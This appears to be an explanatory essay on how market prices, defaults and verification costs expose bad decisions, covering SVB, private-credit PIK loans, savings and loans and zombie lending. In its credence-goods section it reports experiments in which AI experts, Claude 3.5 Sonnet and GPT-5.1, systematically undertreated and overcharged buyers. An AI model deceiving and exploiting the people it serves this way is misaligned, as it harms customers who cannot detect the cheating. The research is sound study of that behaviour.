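# Market prices and default as error signals, and the AI-run activities that lack them

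## What do market prices and defaults reveal that reports do not?

An error signal is information that shows a decision-maker that an earlier decision was wrong. Market prices and defaults are two familiar examples in finance. A market price shows what other people would pay today for something an investor bought earlier. A default, a borrower's failure to make a payment when due, shows a lender that money it counted on has not come. Neither signal depends on the investor's own account of how the investment is doing.

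Organisations are now giving AI systems work in which a bad decision isn't followed by anything as blunt as a market loss or a default. An activity is AI-run if AI systems make or prepare most of the decisions and people review only a few. Trading can be AI-run, and so can sorting job applications. A trader's mistake shows up in market prices sooner or later, but it is much less clear what would reveal a mistake in sorting applications. How much that matters depends on exactly what prices and defaults do, and the example of a single loan shows most of this.

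### One loan, three figures

A lender makes a five-year loan of 100. The borrower must pay 8 a year in interest and repay the 100 at the end. Soon afterwards, interest rates rise or the borrower's business starts to look weaker, so anyone buying the loan would demand a return of 14% a year.

The lender's report need not change. Under amortised cost accounting, a lender records a loan at roughly the amount it paid out, and lowers that figure through an allowance when it expects the borrower to pay less than it owes. If the lender's own staff expect full payment, the report accurately shows an asset of 100 and steady income of 8.

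Marking to market means restating the value of a holding at the price it would fetch today. A buyer who wants 14% will pay 7.0 for a payment of 8 that is a year away (8 ÷ 1.14), 6.2 for one that is two years away (8 ÷ 1.14²), and so on up to the final 108:

7.0 + 6.2 + 5.4 + 4.7 + 56.1 ≈ 79

So the mark shows about 79, a loss of 21, before the borrower has missed anything.

The third figure appears only if the borrower stops paying. Suppose the borrower pays 8 twice and defaults in year three. The loan is then worth whatever the lender can recover. If that is, say, 40, the lender has received a total of 56 on the 100 it lent.

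If the borrower instead pays in full and buyers keep demanding 14%, the mark climbs back to 83 after one year, then 86, 90, 95 and finally 100. The lender has still lost something, because it earned 8 a year on money that could have earned 14, but that loss never shows up as a missed payment.

### Where the mark comes from

Under accounting rules, it matters who supplies the 14%. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, part of the rulebook that companies in much of the world follow, defines fair value as the price a holder would receive for an asset in an orderly sale to another market participant on the day of measurement. The holder's intention to keep the asset is irrelevant, so a lender cannot carry the loan at 100 under this definition merely because it never plans to sell.

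The standard ranks the evidence for a fair value in three levels:

- Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, which IAS Plus' *IFRS 13 — Fair Value Measurement* describes as one with enough trading to supply prices on an ongoing basis. The holder must normally use that price as it stands.
- Level 2 is other observable evidence, such as prices of similar assets or the extra interest that borrowers of similar quality are paying.
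- Level 3 is unobservable. The holder estimates the value with a model and may start from its own data, though it must adjust them if other market participants would reasonably use different ones.

If a valuation mixes observable and unobservable inputs, the lowest-ranked input that significantly affects the result sets its level. Even a Level 1 valuation can exceed what the holder would receive from a sale, because the holder multiplies the quoted price by the quantity it owns, even though selling a very large holding at once might push the price down.

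At Level 3 the lender chooses the discount rate for the loan. At 14% the loan is worth 79, and at 10% it is worth 92. The IFRS Foundation requires the holder to calibrate its model so that its output matches the price paid on the first day, and then to keep the model in line with observable market data. This constrains the estimate, but ties it firmly to a transaction only on the first day. After that, the holder has to decide how far conditions have moved. Loans that do not trade publicly frequently end up at this level, according to a Mondaq summary of a September 2026 statement by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

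### From a falling price to a forced sale

A fall in price does not by itself force anyone to act. An investor who bought shares with her own money can keep them even if their price halves. If she borrowed to buy them, a fall can force her to act, and the margin account is the clearest example.

In a margin account, a broker lends the customer part of the purchase price and keeps the securities as collateral. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts*, a customer buys $16,000 of securities, half of it with borrowed money. The securities fall to $12,000. She still owes $8,000, so her equity (what would be left after repaying the broker) is $4,000. If the broker requires equity of at least 40% of the market value, she needs $4,800 and is $800 short. The broker can then make a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities.

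If she does not pay, the broker sells some of her securities to repay debt. The sale leaves her equity at $4,000, so the broker has to sell $2,000 of securities to make that 40% of the account, even though the shortfall is only $800. Most margin agreements let the broker sell without waiting for her answer or even making the call. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, warns in its guide *Know What Triggers a Margin Call* that she also can't choose which holdings are sold.

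The same arithmetic applies to a whole firm, which is insolvent when it owes more than it owns or cannot pay what is due. Suppose the lender in the example financed its loan of 100 with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own. Its report shows equity of 10, but at a mark of 79 it owes 11 more than it owns. It can still operate for years as long as its creditors don't ask for their money.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, was in a similar position in 2022. It had put deposits into long-dated US Treasury bonds and agency-issued mortgage securities, whose prices fell as interest rates rose. American rules let a bank carry such securities at amortised cost if it intends, and is able, to hold them to maturity. Walker (2023), in *Accounting for Debt Securities in the Age of Silicon Valley Bank*, reports that securities carried this way made up 43% of SVB's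 assets at the end of 2022 and were worth $15 billion less than their carrying value. The bank did not have to deduct that loss from its assets or its regulatory capital unless it sold. Selling the whole portfolio would have wiped out up to 95% of its tangible common equity, roughly the shareholders' cushion against losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023), SVB still counted as well capitalised in 2022.

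This loss was public. SVB printed the market value in parentheses on its balance sheet, as the rules required, but nobody had to act on the figure.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold nearly all the securities it carried at market value, at a loss of $1.8 billion, and that it planned to raise new capital. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day. SVB's equity was $15.5 billion. On 10 March further requests reached $100 billion, the bank could not meet them, and the state regulator seized it.

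Before SVB failed, supervisors had given it an overall rating whose definition includes the words "unlikely to fail", and a liquidity rating of satisfactory. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that the bank's ratings at the time of the failure did not match its true condition. The bank's own simulations of rising interest rates had also given its managers a false sense of safety, though supervisors noticed this defect and reported it to the bank in November 2022.

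There is a serious case against marking everything to market, but it holds only for those who can wait for their assets to pay out. Banks have long argued that the practice fills their accounts with losses that will never be realised, and Walker adds that the resulting swings in reported capital could cut smaller banks off from emergency funding just when they need it. SVB's bonds were very likely to pay in full, and the loss would have faded as a price of 79 climbs back to 100, but SVB could wait for that only if its depositors stayed.

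### Price is a judgement, default is a fact

The economist Friedrich Hayek valued prices because they draw on knowledge scattered among many people. A price is still an opinion about the future, though, and buyers can all be wrong, so a price that contradicts a report does not prove the report false.

The loan shows how hard such an opinion is to check. Take a buyer who needs to earn 8% on average and expects to recover 40 after any default. She would pay about 79 if she put the chance of default at 9% a year. On those assumptions, the borrower has about a 62% chance of getting through all five years without defaulting, so neither full repayment nor a default would prove whether 79 was the right price. It takes the results of many similar loans to test her judgement.

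A default is much harder to dispute, because the borrower either paid on time or did not. But defaults come late. Madison Capital Funding, a Chicago lender to mid-sized companies, graded its loans from A to F. A loan fell to C when the borrower broke a covenant (a promise in the loan contract other than payment itself) and to D if breaches continued or cash ran short. It fell to E only when the borrower failed to make required payments, and F meant a write-off.

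Madison also shows how prices and defaults can lead to different conclusions. The firm made loans and, a month or two later, sold portions of them to investment funds it managed. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Madison Capital Funding LLC* (2026), it made 143 such sales between March and May 2020 at face value less the unamortised loan fee, as it had before the pandemic, even though new borrowers were having to pay higher interest rates. All but one of the loans kept performing or were fully repaid, so judged by defaults, Madison had made almost no mistakes. The SEC objected to the prices because Madison had certified each sale as being at fair market value without working out how the market disruption had affected the loans' value. Madison settled without admitting or denying the findings, having already reimbursed the funds about $5 million plus interest.

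How much the funds overpaid is uncertain. BDO's *SEC Enforcement*, an accounting firm's reading of the order, notes that the regulator did not claim every loan was mispriced. The reimbursement is a rough guide at best to the overpayment. But a fund that pays 100 for a loan worth 79 has lost 21 to the seller even if the borrower never misses a payment, and a record of defaults does not show that loss.

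### Five properties of a financial error signal

At their best, market prices and defaults have five properties that make them useful error signals, and these properties have little to do with money itself.

- It comes from someone who pays for being wrong. A buyer who gives 79 for a loan worth 60 is out of pocket by 19. Madison's sales also passed an independent review agent, but the agent relied on Madison's certificate and had no duty to work out a fair value of its own.
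- It arrives without the manager's consent. A lender cannot veto a borrower's missed payment, and a customer cannot veto her broker's sale. A manager who values a Level 3 asset, on the other hand, helps to write the signal that is supposed to check him.
- It has a date. A loan contract fixes the days on which cash is due, so an argument about whether the loan is sound ends in year five at the latest. Such a day is a settlement event: a dated event, outside the manager's control, at which a claim about value meets cash or fact. A sale can do the same job, and so can a court ruling.
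- It is in the same unit as the goal. The lender wants money and the loss is in money, so anyone can set a loss of 21 against income of 8. Supervisors graded SVB on a short numerical scale, and no arithmetic leads from a grade of 3 to a gap of $15 billion.
- It forces action. The margin call does this, and so does a queue of depositors. The parenthetical figure on SVB's balance sheet did not.

Few signals in finance have all five properties. The price of a share does not force an investor who owns it outright to act, and a default may come years after the decision that caused it. A signal can have some properties and lack others, so checking for each one is more useful than asking only whether a market exists. SVB's managers, for example, could not veto the market prices of its securities, but until March 2023 those prices did not force a response.

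Applying the checklist to AI-run activities raises the questions of where such a signal is missing and whether its absence only delays the discovery of bad decisions or can prevent it. SVB is evidence that the absence of a signal delays discovery. But SVB's depositors could demand their money on any working day, and an activity can go wrong without leaving anyone with a claim payable on demand.

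## How long can losses stay hidden in finance when nothing trades?

Large parts of finance have no market price to check the manager's valuation against. In private credit, investment funds rather than banks lend to mid-sized companies on privately negotiated terms, and the loans hardly ever trade. The FSB, which coordinates national financial authorities, estimates in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) that this market totaled between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Most of the loans are classified as Level 3, so the fund that owns a loan also estimates its value, typically once a quarter.

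Even when nothing trades, a default should expose a bad loan. But a default is hard to dispute only while the loan's original terms stand, and the lender and borrower can agree to change them.

### How a lender puts off a default

The borrower in the earlier example, who owes 100 at 8% for five years, might have a failing business that can still pay 8 a year but will not be able to repay the 100. The lender can extend the maturity from year five to year eight. The borrower then misses no payment in year five, because only interest is due.

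If the borrower can't pay the interest either, the lender can accept payment in kind (PIK), which means adding the unpaid interest to the loan. At 8% interest, a loan of 100 grows to 108 after one year, 116.6 after two and 146.9 after five. By then the lender has reported 46.9 of interest income and received no cash. If the borrower then closes and the lender recovers 60, the lender has lost 40 of the money it lent but reports a loss of 86.9, because it also has to write off the 46.9 of interest it never received.

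A lender can get the same effect by lending the borrower the interest due each year (8 in the first, 8.64 in the second, and so on) and taking it straight back as payment. The debt grows by the same amount, but the records now show a punctual cash payment every year next to a new loan. This is evergreening, a term economists also use more broadly for any lending meant to keep an old loan from going bad. A company that survives only on such lending is called a zombie.

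The lender has good reasons to agree to PIK. A declared default lets it demand the whole balance immediately, but ABF Journal's *The PIK Divide* points out that default also starts a formal restructuring, in which the lender has to book losses on a loan it had carried near face value. With PIK, the loan still counts as performing and the lender can leave its valuation unchanged.

PIK is not proof of trouble. Some loans allow it from the first day, while others let the borrower switch to it later, which is more worrying. A study cited by the FSB found that a later switch was associated with a rise of 1 to 2 percentage points in the chance of falling behind on payments in the next quarter, from a usual 3%, so most borrowers that switch don't fall behind straight away. About 12% of loans in the FSB's figures use PIK, roughly half of them through a later switch. Blue Vault's *PIK Is Rising While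 Spreads Compress* (2026) cites a count by Federal Reserve Bank of Boston researchers in which the share of loans using PIK rose from about 6% in early 2022 to roughly 10% in early 2026.

Lenders seem to lower their marks only slightly when a borrower switches from cash interest to payment in kind (PIK). Fischer's *Octus Identifies 27 Private Credit Borrowers Shifting Portion of Interest to PIK* lists companies that paid all their interest in cash in the third quarter of 2025 and moved some or all of it to PIK in the fourth. Lenders lowered their marks on most of these companies, but the average reduction was minimal.

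These arrangements also make the default rate harder to determine. The FSB cites an estimate of about 1% for outright defaults and around 5% including restructurings in which the lender in effect bails out the borrower. Forensic Risk Alliance's *The Forensic Anatomy Of Private Credit Disputes* (2026) cites the rating agency Fitch's figure of 9.2% for American private credit in 2025. The samples may differ too, but the 1% figure is very incomplete on its own.

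The SEC's staff addressed several of these practices in a September 2026 statement. According to Mondaq's *SEC Calls For Rigor In Private Credit Valuation Practices, Disclosures*, they want funds to disclose extensions and other loan changes that headline statistics may hide, to explain when they stop counting interest as income, and to say whether PIK makes up a growing part of what they report. They also said that a lack of timely information from a borrower doesn't excuse a manager from estimating fair value. Mondaq notes that the statement creates no new legal obligations.

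### The same loan on several books

It is hard to test whether managers use their freedom over marks to flatter their results. Comparing average marks between funds proves little, because funds with a lot of PIK income tend to lend to weaker borrowers. Alexandra Dogaru of UC Berkeley avoided this problem in *Same Loan, Different Marks* (August 2026), which the investment author Larry Swedroe has summarised. Several funds often share one large private loan, so she compared the marks they put on it in the same quarter.

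She studied business development companies (BDCs), American lending funds that must publish a value, or mark, for each loan they hold. Her sample covers 110 BDCs from the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, with 8,730 loans and 97,092 marks. Her regressions use loan-by-quarter fixed effects, so they compare each mark only with the average mark on the same loan in the same quarter. The borrower, the contract and the date therefore can't explain the differences between funds.

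The funds mostly agree. The median gap between the highest and lowest mark on a loan is 0.02 points per 100 of face value. But the gap is at least 1.95 points in one case in ten, and at least 11.69 in one in a hundred. It exceeds five points in 6% of all cases, and in 17% of those where the average mark is below 95.

When funds hold the same loan, the one with more PIK income tends to report the higher mark. Dogaru's overall coefficient is 1.89, so a fund that gets 13% of its income in PIK marks the loan about a quarter of a point higher (1.89 × 0.13) than a fund that gets none. The coefficient is close to zero for loans that the other holders value above 99.5, and 3.31 for loans they value between 90 and 98. It is larger still below 90, but she has too few such loans to measure it well.

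Managers have a financial reason to do this. Among 132 BDCs whose filings describe the fee, 126 count PIK interest in the income on which the manager earns an incentive fee, and the fund pays that fee every quarter, before the borrower has paid any cash. In 95 of them, unrealised losses also reduce a separate fee on capital gains. However, the effect appears on loans that pay cash and not on the PIK loans themselves, which doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that managers are protecting their PIK loans. Swedroe takes this to mean that the incentive affects the whole portfolio.

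Dogaru found that, among loans held by a single BDC, more PIK income predicted larger markdowns later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if funds with more PIK income marked their loans higher because they knew their borrowers better.

She also used the fact that funds close their financial years at different times, so one holder of a loan may face its annual audit while another files an unaudited quarterly report. One quarter before the audit, the coefficient stands at 6.77. It drops to 1.84 for the quarter that the auditors examine, then climbs back to 4.01 and, three months later, to 5.40. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only 16 funds, most of them in two management groups.

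Having more holders makes no clear difference. The coefficient is 1.78 when two funds hold the loan and 1.75 when nine or more do. The coefficient is close to zero when at least three-quarters of the holders report the same price. Other funds' prices apparently put little pressure on a fund that never has to defend its own price against them.

The study can't show how far marks as a whole are from the loans' true value. If every holder values a loan at 98 and a buyer would pay 85, the holders' marks don't differ, so Dogaru's method detects no error. The measured bias is also small, a fraction of a point on most loans.

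There is evidence that outside appraisers keep managers in line. Swedroe, in *Understanding Valuation Discipline in Private Credit*, reports a December 2025 study in which Young Soo Jang and Ginha Kim compared one valuation firm's internal appraisals with the marks that funds published. Only 4% of the marks were above the appraiser's recommended range. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nearly 5% were more than five points above the recommended value, which Jang and Kim attribute mainly to managers having information that appraisers lacked. The appraisals themselves could still be wrong, however, because the appraiser has no market price to work from either.

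Across the private credit market as a whole, losses ordinarily seem to stay hidden for months. In a June 2026 paper discussed in Swedroe's *Is Private Credit Actually Calm*, the independent researcher Hoyeon Kang compared an index of private loans with the daily prices of traded securities backed by corporate loans. The traded prices predicted the private index's returns one quarter later. When Kang corrected for smoothing in the index's returns, its worst fall deepened from 6.7% to 9.0%. This kind of correction can only make the timing of reported losses more realistic, so it can't find a loss that no fund has yet included in its valuations.

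### When the market price is the misleading figure

All of this assumes that a market price would be closer to the truth, but during the 2008 financial crisis many bankers argued that it was further away. They were worried about fire sales, in which an owner who needs cash at once has to sell while the usual buyers are also short of cash. Suppose the borrower in the example is sound, but the only buyers with money want a 20% return and so will pay only 64 for the loan. If other banks must then value similar loans at 64, their capital shrinks, some of them have to sell too, and the price falls further.

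In October 2008 Congress ordered a study of fair-value accounting. That December the SEC's staff advised against suspending it, concluding that it had played no meaningful part in the year's bank failures. They blamed the failures on credit losses and, in some cases, a loss of confidence. American standard-setters nevertheless eased the guidance for inactive markets in April 2009.

Later research mostly supports the staff. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) found little evidence that the accounting rules had caused fire sales or excessive write-downs, and more signs that banks had overvalued their assets. Banks carried most ordinary loans at cost, so market prices didn't affect the loans' reported values. According to *What the financial crisis teaches us*, a summary of research on bank reporting, banks disclosed their risky exposures late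 and delayed recognising losses on loans. Investors did not react strongly when banks first revealed their subprime holdings, which weakens the argument that disclosure would have started a panic.

The fire-sale argument is still right about some prices, and the definition of fair value partly allows for it by specifying the price in an orderly sale. But it doesn't make the lender's own figure more reliable, since a market price of 64 can be too low for a loan while the lender's mark of 100 is too high. The argument is strongest against rules that force a bank to act on a price as soon as it falls. A regulator could instead require banks to publish the price and give them time to respond, though SVB shows that a bank may not act in that time.

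### Who asks for the money

Even a manager who can choose the mark must pay withdrawals in cash. If a fund reports 100 for assets worth 90, an investor who leaves at 100 takes the difference from those who stay, so anyone who suspects the mark is too high has a reason to leave early. The FSB reports that several private credit funds received withdrawal requests above their limits in early 2026. In some funds, the limit was 5% of net assets. Some managers paid only up to the limit, which protected the funds' cash but may also have prompted more investors to request withdrawals.

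Occasionally a deal happens to put a market price beside a fund's reported value. In November 2025 the asset manager Blue Owl tried to merge an unlisted lending fund into a listed one. Swedroe recounts in *Is Private Credit's Smooth Ride Real* that the listed fund's shares traded about 20% below the reported value of its assets, and that the exchange formula used the lower of the two figures. Investors in the unlisted fund, which had reported almost no losses, would therefore have faced a comparable loss on paper as soon as the deal closed. The boards withdrew the merger within two weeks. The listed shares may have been underpriced, but until the merger was proposed, investors in the unlisted fund had not needed to consider whether the market price or the reported value was more accurate.

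Bankruptcy can expose much more, because investigators can then compare different lenders' records. First Brands, an American maker of car parts, reported about $9.3 billion of obligations when it entered bankruptcy in September 2025. Forensic Risk Alliance notes allegations that the company had pledged the same customer invoices to several lenders. A lender would struggle to spot a double pledge from its own files, because the other pledge is in another lender's files. Federal prosecutors allege that former executives of Tricolor, a car dealer and lender that also collapsed, pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only a fraction of that in genuine assets. These remain allegations, and they concern borrowers deceiving lenders rather than lenders postponing their own losses, but in both cases the alleged concealment lasted only while new money kept coming in.

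### Two delays of about a decade

American savings and loan associations used short-term deposits to fund long mortgages at fixed rates. Around 1980, short-term interest rates rose far above what the mortgages earned. Many associations were insolvent at market prices, but they carried their mortgages at cost. Regulators cut the minimum capital from 5% to 3% and let associations that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over many years. In 1983, by one official estimate, paying off the insured depositors of the insolvent associations would have cost about $25 billion, but the government's insurance fund had about $6 billion.

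Depositors had no reason to withdraw their money, because the government insured it. Interest rates then fell and some associations recovered. Others put insured deposits into risky property lending. This made sense for owners with no capital left to lose, because they would keep any gains and the insurer would bear the losses.

The insurance fund was itself insolvent by the end of 1986. Congress recognized the losses in August 1989, when it set up an agency to close failed associations with public money. Curry and Shibut, two economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, calculated in 2000 that the clean-up had cost $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. The delay doesn't account for all of the increase from $25 billion, since regional property slumps also added losses. But closing the associations earlier would have prevented a good part of the later lending.

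In Japan, share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and land prices in about 1991. Banks had lent heavily against land, and many would have struggled to meet their capital requirements if they had written off the bad loans. They kept the borrowers going instead. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), identified these "zombies" as companies that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have paid on the same debt. Up to 1993, zombies made up between 5% and 15% of the listed firms they studied. After 1994, the share was above 25% every year.

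Several large financial firms failed in 1997 and 1998, but the lending continued. The government finally forced banks to recognize their losses. It sent in special inspectors from 2001, and in October 2002 it told the major banks to halve the share of bad loans on their books by March 2005. That share fell from 8.4% in March 2002 to 2.9% in March 2005, about fourteen years after land prices began to fall.

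While cash is still owed, the lack of a market price only delays the point at which a lender must face a loss, and the length of the delay depends on who can demand the cash. SVB lasted two days after announcing its loss because most of its depositors had balances above the insurance limit and could leave at once. The savings and loans lasted most of a decade because their depositors were insured. Interest rates matter too, because a debt that grows by unpaid interest doubles in nine years at 8% but in 35 years at 2%. Japan's very low rates therefore made waiting cheap. Some borrowers recover in the meantime. If they don't, somebody eventually has to absorb the unpaid claim, which is usually larger than before.

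Japan also suffered losses that inspectors could not calculate from the banks' loan books. Caballero and colleagues found that healthy companies in industries crowded with zombies invested less and hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The banks eventually wrote off their loans to the zombies, but nobody held a claim on the factories that healthy competitors never built, so nobody ever had to write off that loss.

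## What makes an activity reveal or conceal its own errors?

Many losses in ordinary work, like Japan's unbuilt factories, leave no unpaid claim. When a mechanic replaces a sound part, the customer gets a working car and a bill, and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal that she wasted her money. Economists have studied this problem in markets for expert services, and political scientists a version of it in government agencies. A recent economic model extends the analysis to work done by AI.

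### Why customers keep going back to a bad expert

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A restaurant meal is not a credence good, because the diner knows by the end of the evening whether she liked it, and a bad restaurant loses her business.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the term "credence goods" for cases in which the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. *The Economics of Credence Goods* explains that other economists apply the term to goods such as organic food, where the buyer knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it.

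An expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment can cheat in three ways: by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or doing one job and charging for a more expensive one (overcharging). If a mechanic does too little, the strange noise comes back and the customer can take her car elsewhere. If he does too much, the car runs exactly as it would have after an honest repair, so her decision to return can't depend on his honesty. She may even recommend him. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that she might catch an unnecessary repair by inspecting the old part, but only if she knows what a worn part looks like.

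Researchers can measure such errors by sending in a customer whose needs they already know. In a field experiment published in 2020, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment. An ordinary patient who accepted it would have gone home with a filling and a tooth that didn't hurt, just as a patient who needed the filling would have.

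### The same market with AI experts

Economists often study these incentives with a simple game. A buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only an expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only a small problem, while a thorough one costs him 6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and she gets 1.6 if she stays away.

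With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one. The buyer then has an even chance of receiving 10, so at a price of 3 she can expect to gain 5 − 3 = 2, which is just enough for her to buy. The expert makes 1, so their combined gain is 3. An honest expert would solve every problem at an average cost of 4, for a combined gain of 6. Half of the possible gain is therefore lost, even though competition has pushed the price about as low as it can go.

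In theory, either liability or verifiability recovers all of it. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment she got and pays the price posted for it, so an expert who earns the same profit on both treatments has no reason to pick the wrong one.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran this game online with American participants as buyers. Some faced human experts and others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, which was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. With no rules, 66% of buyers approached a human expert but only 44% to 50% approached an AI one, depending on what data the model had received. Their caution was justified, because the model always gave the cheap treatment at the higher price, while only 15% to 20% of the human experts overcharged.

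Cheating was still profitable. In the basic version with no rules, AI experts earned 5.19 per group of four buyers, while human experts earned 3.2 despite having more customers. The four buyers facing AI experts earned 3.58 in total, but would have earned 6.4 if they had all stayed away. Under liability, the difference in trust disappeared, and 77% to 78% of buyers approached an expert, whether AI or human.

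Buyers in that experiment learned their results only at the end, so they could not punish anyone. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) added repeat purchases by having copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each AI buyer received a record of its past choices and payoffs, so a buyer that had paid and still had its problem could work out that it had been undertreated.

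Prices fell in the early rounds, and from the fourth round on, almost every buyer bought. Experts told to be selfish still undertreated nearly every big problem, and experts with no stated goal did much the same.

Buyers facing selfish experts earned less when they could recognise individual experts, even though recognition let them avoid anyone who had cheated them. Each group of four buyers earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when the experts were anonymous and about $102 for never buying. When the experts had no stated goal, recognition raised the buyers' earnings from $103 to $184, even though most of the cheating continued. Erlei and Meub found that buyers reacted to how low the prices were and ignored what the mark-ups implied about the expert's incentives.

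This simulation used only one model, and newer models may be better buyers. Switching experts also does little good when every expert cheats, so a buyer's only remaining option is to leave the market. These buyers could have left, and they had a running record of their losses, but they kept buying. Instructions influenced the experts far more than customers did. Experts told to care about fairness or the joint payoff rarely undertreated anyone.

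### Seeing the work and seeing the result

A manager often has the same difficulty with her own staff. In *Bureaucracy* (2000, first published in 1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs (the work staff do from day to day) and outcomes (what changes in the world as a result). A manager may be able to observe both, one or neither.

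| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office, which can count the returns it processes and the money it collects |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime, which can inspect every drill but can't tell whether it would win a war |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army in wartime, whose generals can't watch each unit but learn who took the hill |
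| Coping | No | No | A police force, whose chief sees neither how an officer calms a quarrel nor what would have happened otherwise |

The army appears twice because its type differs between peace and war. A war is a settlement event that exposes an army's errors, but until one comes, officers judge soldiers by what they can see, such as drill and equipment. Wilson argued that managers of procedural agencies in general do the same. Their staff learn to follow the procedure, whether or not it works, because managers can check that they followed it.

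Private ownership doesn't remove the problem. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, an essay on police and prisons, Wilson (1993) looked for guidance to private schools, colleges and hospitals, whose goals are just as hard to measure. A private college has customers and prices, but its students can't easily tell how much they would have learned elsewhere.

Handing work to AI is likely to change the table's column for the visibility of the work much more than its column for the visibility of the result. A police officer leaves a short report of an encounter, while an AI agent can leave a log of every message it sent and every tool it used. The log makes the work visible but not the result, so a coping activity that an organisation hands to AI tends to become a procedural one. Managers get much more to inspect, and may mistake a clean log for a good outcome.

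The credence-goods experiments give some reason to doubt that seeing the work is enough to reveal errors. Verifiability lets buyers see which treatment they received, as a log would, but they still don't know which treatment they needed. In Erlei's markets with human experts, verifiability made no measurable difference to how many buyers took part or how much they gained, while liability, which makes experts responsible for the result, improved both. Erlei and Meub likewise found little benefit from verifiability among AI agents.

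### What it costs to check

Most results are neither plainly visible nor completely hidden. Someone could find out whether the work was good, at a price. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), write that price as an equation:

c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

- c_H is the cost for a human to verify the result of a task.
- t_fb is the feedback latency, the time between an action and the moment its true result becomes known.
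- S is the checker's stock of experience. It divides the waiting time because an experienced checker can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out.
- w(S) is the checker's wage, which depends on S because experienced people cost more.

Catalini and colleagues multiply the expert checker's wage by the waiting time. They reason that she is responsible for the outcome until the truth is known, so her price has to cover that liability as well as her working hours.

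A compiler, the program that translates code into something a computer can run, rejects a faulty line almost at once, while a venture investment in a young company may take years to succeed or fail. If the compiler takes one second and the investment takes eight years, the investment costs about 250 million times as much to verify, assuming the same checker is paid the same wage for the whole wait.

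That ratio is useful only for showing the direction. A venture investor can be responsible for thirty companies at once, but the equation counts the full eight years for each one. The compiler catches only some kinds of error. Code that compiles can still pay the wrong supplier, and that mistake may go unnoticed for months.

The wage term makes it unclear whether experience lowers the cost of checking. Suppose one checker has twice the experience of another. Her checks cost half as much if both earn the same wage, but about 40% more if she earns 2.8 times as much. Catalini and colleagues model both possibilities. In their core model, AI takes over the junior work through which people gain experience, so experience, S, falls and checking becomes more expensive. In an extension, wages rise faster than experience, so checks by the most experienced people cost the most. Taken alone, the extension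 implies that a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, unless scarcity let the remaining experts charge more. Only data on wages and checking speed could show which effect is larger.

Whether anyone actually checks depends on two comparisons. A firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than the human wage. It pays for verification when c_H is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. Together these divide work into four zones:

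- In the safe industrial zone, AI does the task cheaply and people can afford to check it. Mathematical proofs belong here, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one.
- In the runaway risk zone, AI does the task cheaply but checking costs more than the firm will pay. Corporate strategy could end up here, since its results take years to appear.
- In the human artisan zone, AI is still too expensive but people can check the work. A plumber's repair would fit, because a bad joint soon leaks.
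- In the pure tacit zone, AI is too expensive and so is checking. Much of diplomacy probably belongs here.

Whether a task falls in the runaway risk zone depends on the firm's budget for finding errors as well as on the technology. A firm that pays for its own mistakes will spend a lot on finding them. If the harm falls on outsiders who can't sue, the firm spends less, and a task that the victims would gladly have paid to check moves into the zone. Stronger liability can move it back without any change in the technology.

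The model is theoretical and has not been calibrated to data, so it can suggest which tasks are harder to verify than others, but not how much of the economy lies in each zone. The paper's warning of a "hollow economy", with high output and little real value, goes well beyond what this equation supports.

The equation also handles the dentist example poorly. An unnecessary filling may never be discovered, so the feedback latency is infinite and the equation makes verification infinitely expensive. Yet a second dentist could examine the tooth before anyone drilled it, for the price of an appointment. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting experience and better monitoring shorten the effective latency. But an eventual result and a second opinion are different kinds of evidence. A bad investment eventually runs out of money whatever anyone thinks of it, while a second dentist can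 share the first one's mistaken beliefs about when to drill.

### Five questions for any activity

These theories suggest testing whether news of a mistake can reach someone able to use it. A good financial signal does more than this test requires. A margin call, for example, is denominated in money and forces a response.

This question is best asked about one kind of error at a time. If the noise in a car returns, the customer can tell that the mechanic did too little (undertreatment), but it doesn't reveal unnecessary work (overtreatment). A signal that exposes one of these errors can also encourage the other. When Erlei and Meub let buyers recognise experts that had instructions to maximise the joint payoff, undertreatment fell by about 7 percentage points and overtreatment rose by about 11. Overcharging, which buyers also can't see, fell too, so the experts weren't simply switching to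 errors that buyers couldn't detect. But anyone who counted only unsolved problems would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in unnecessary work.

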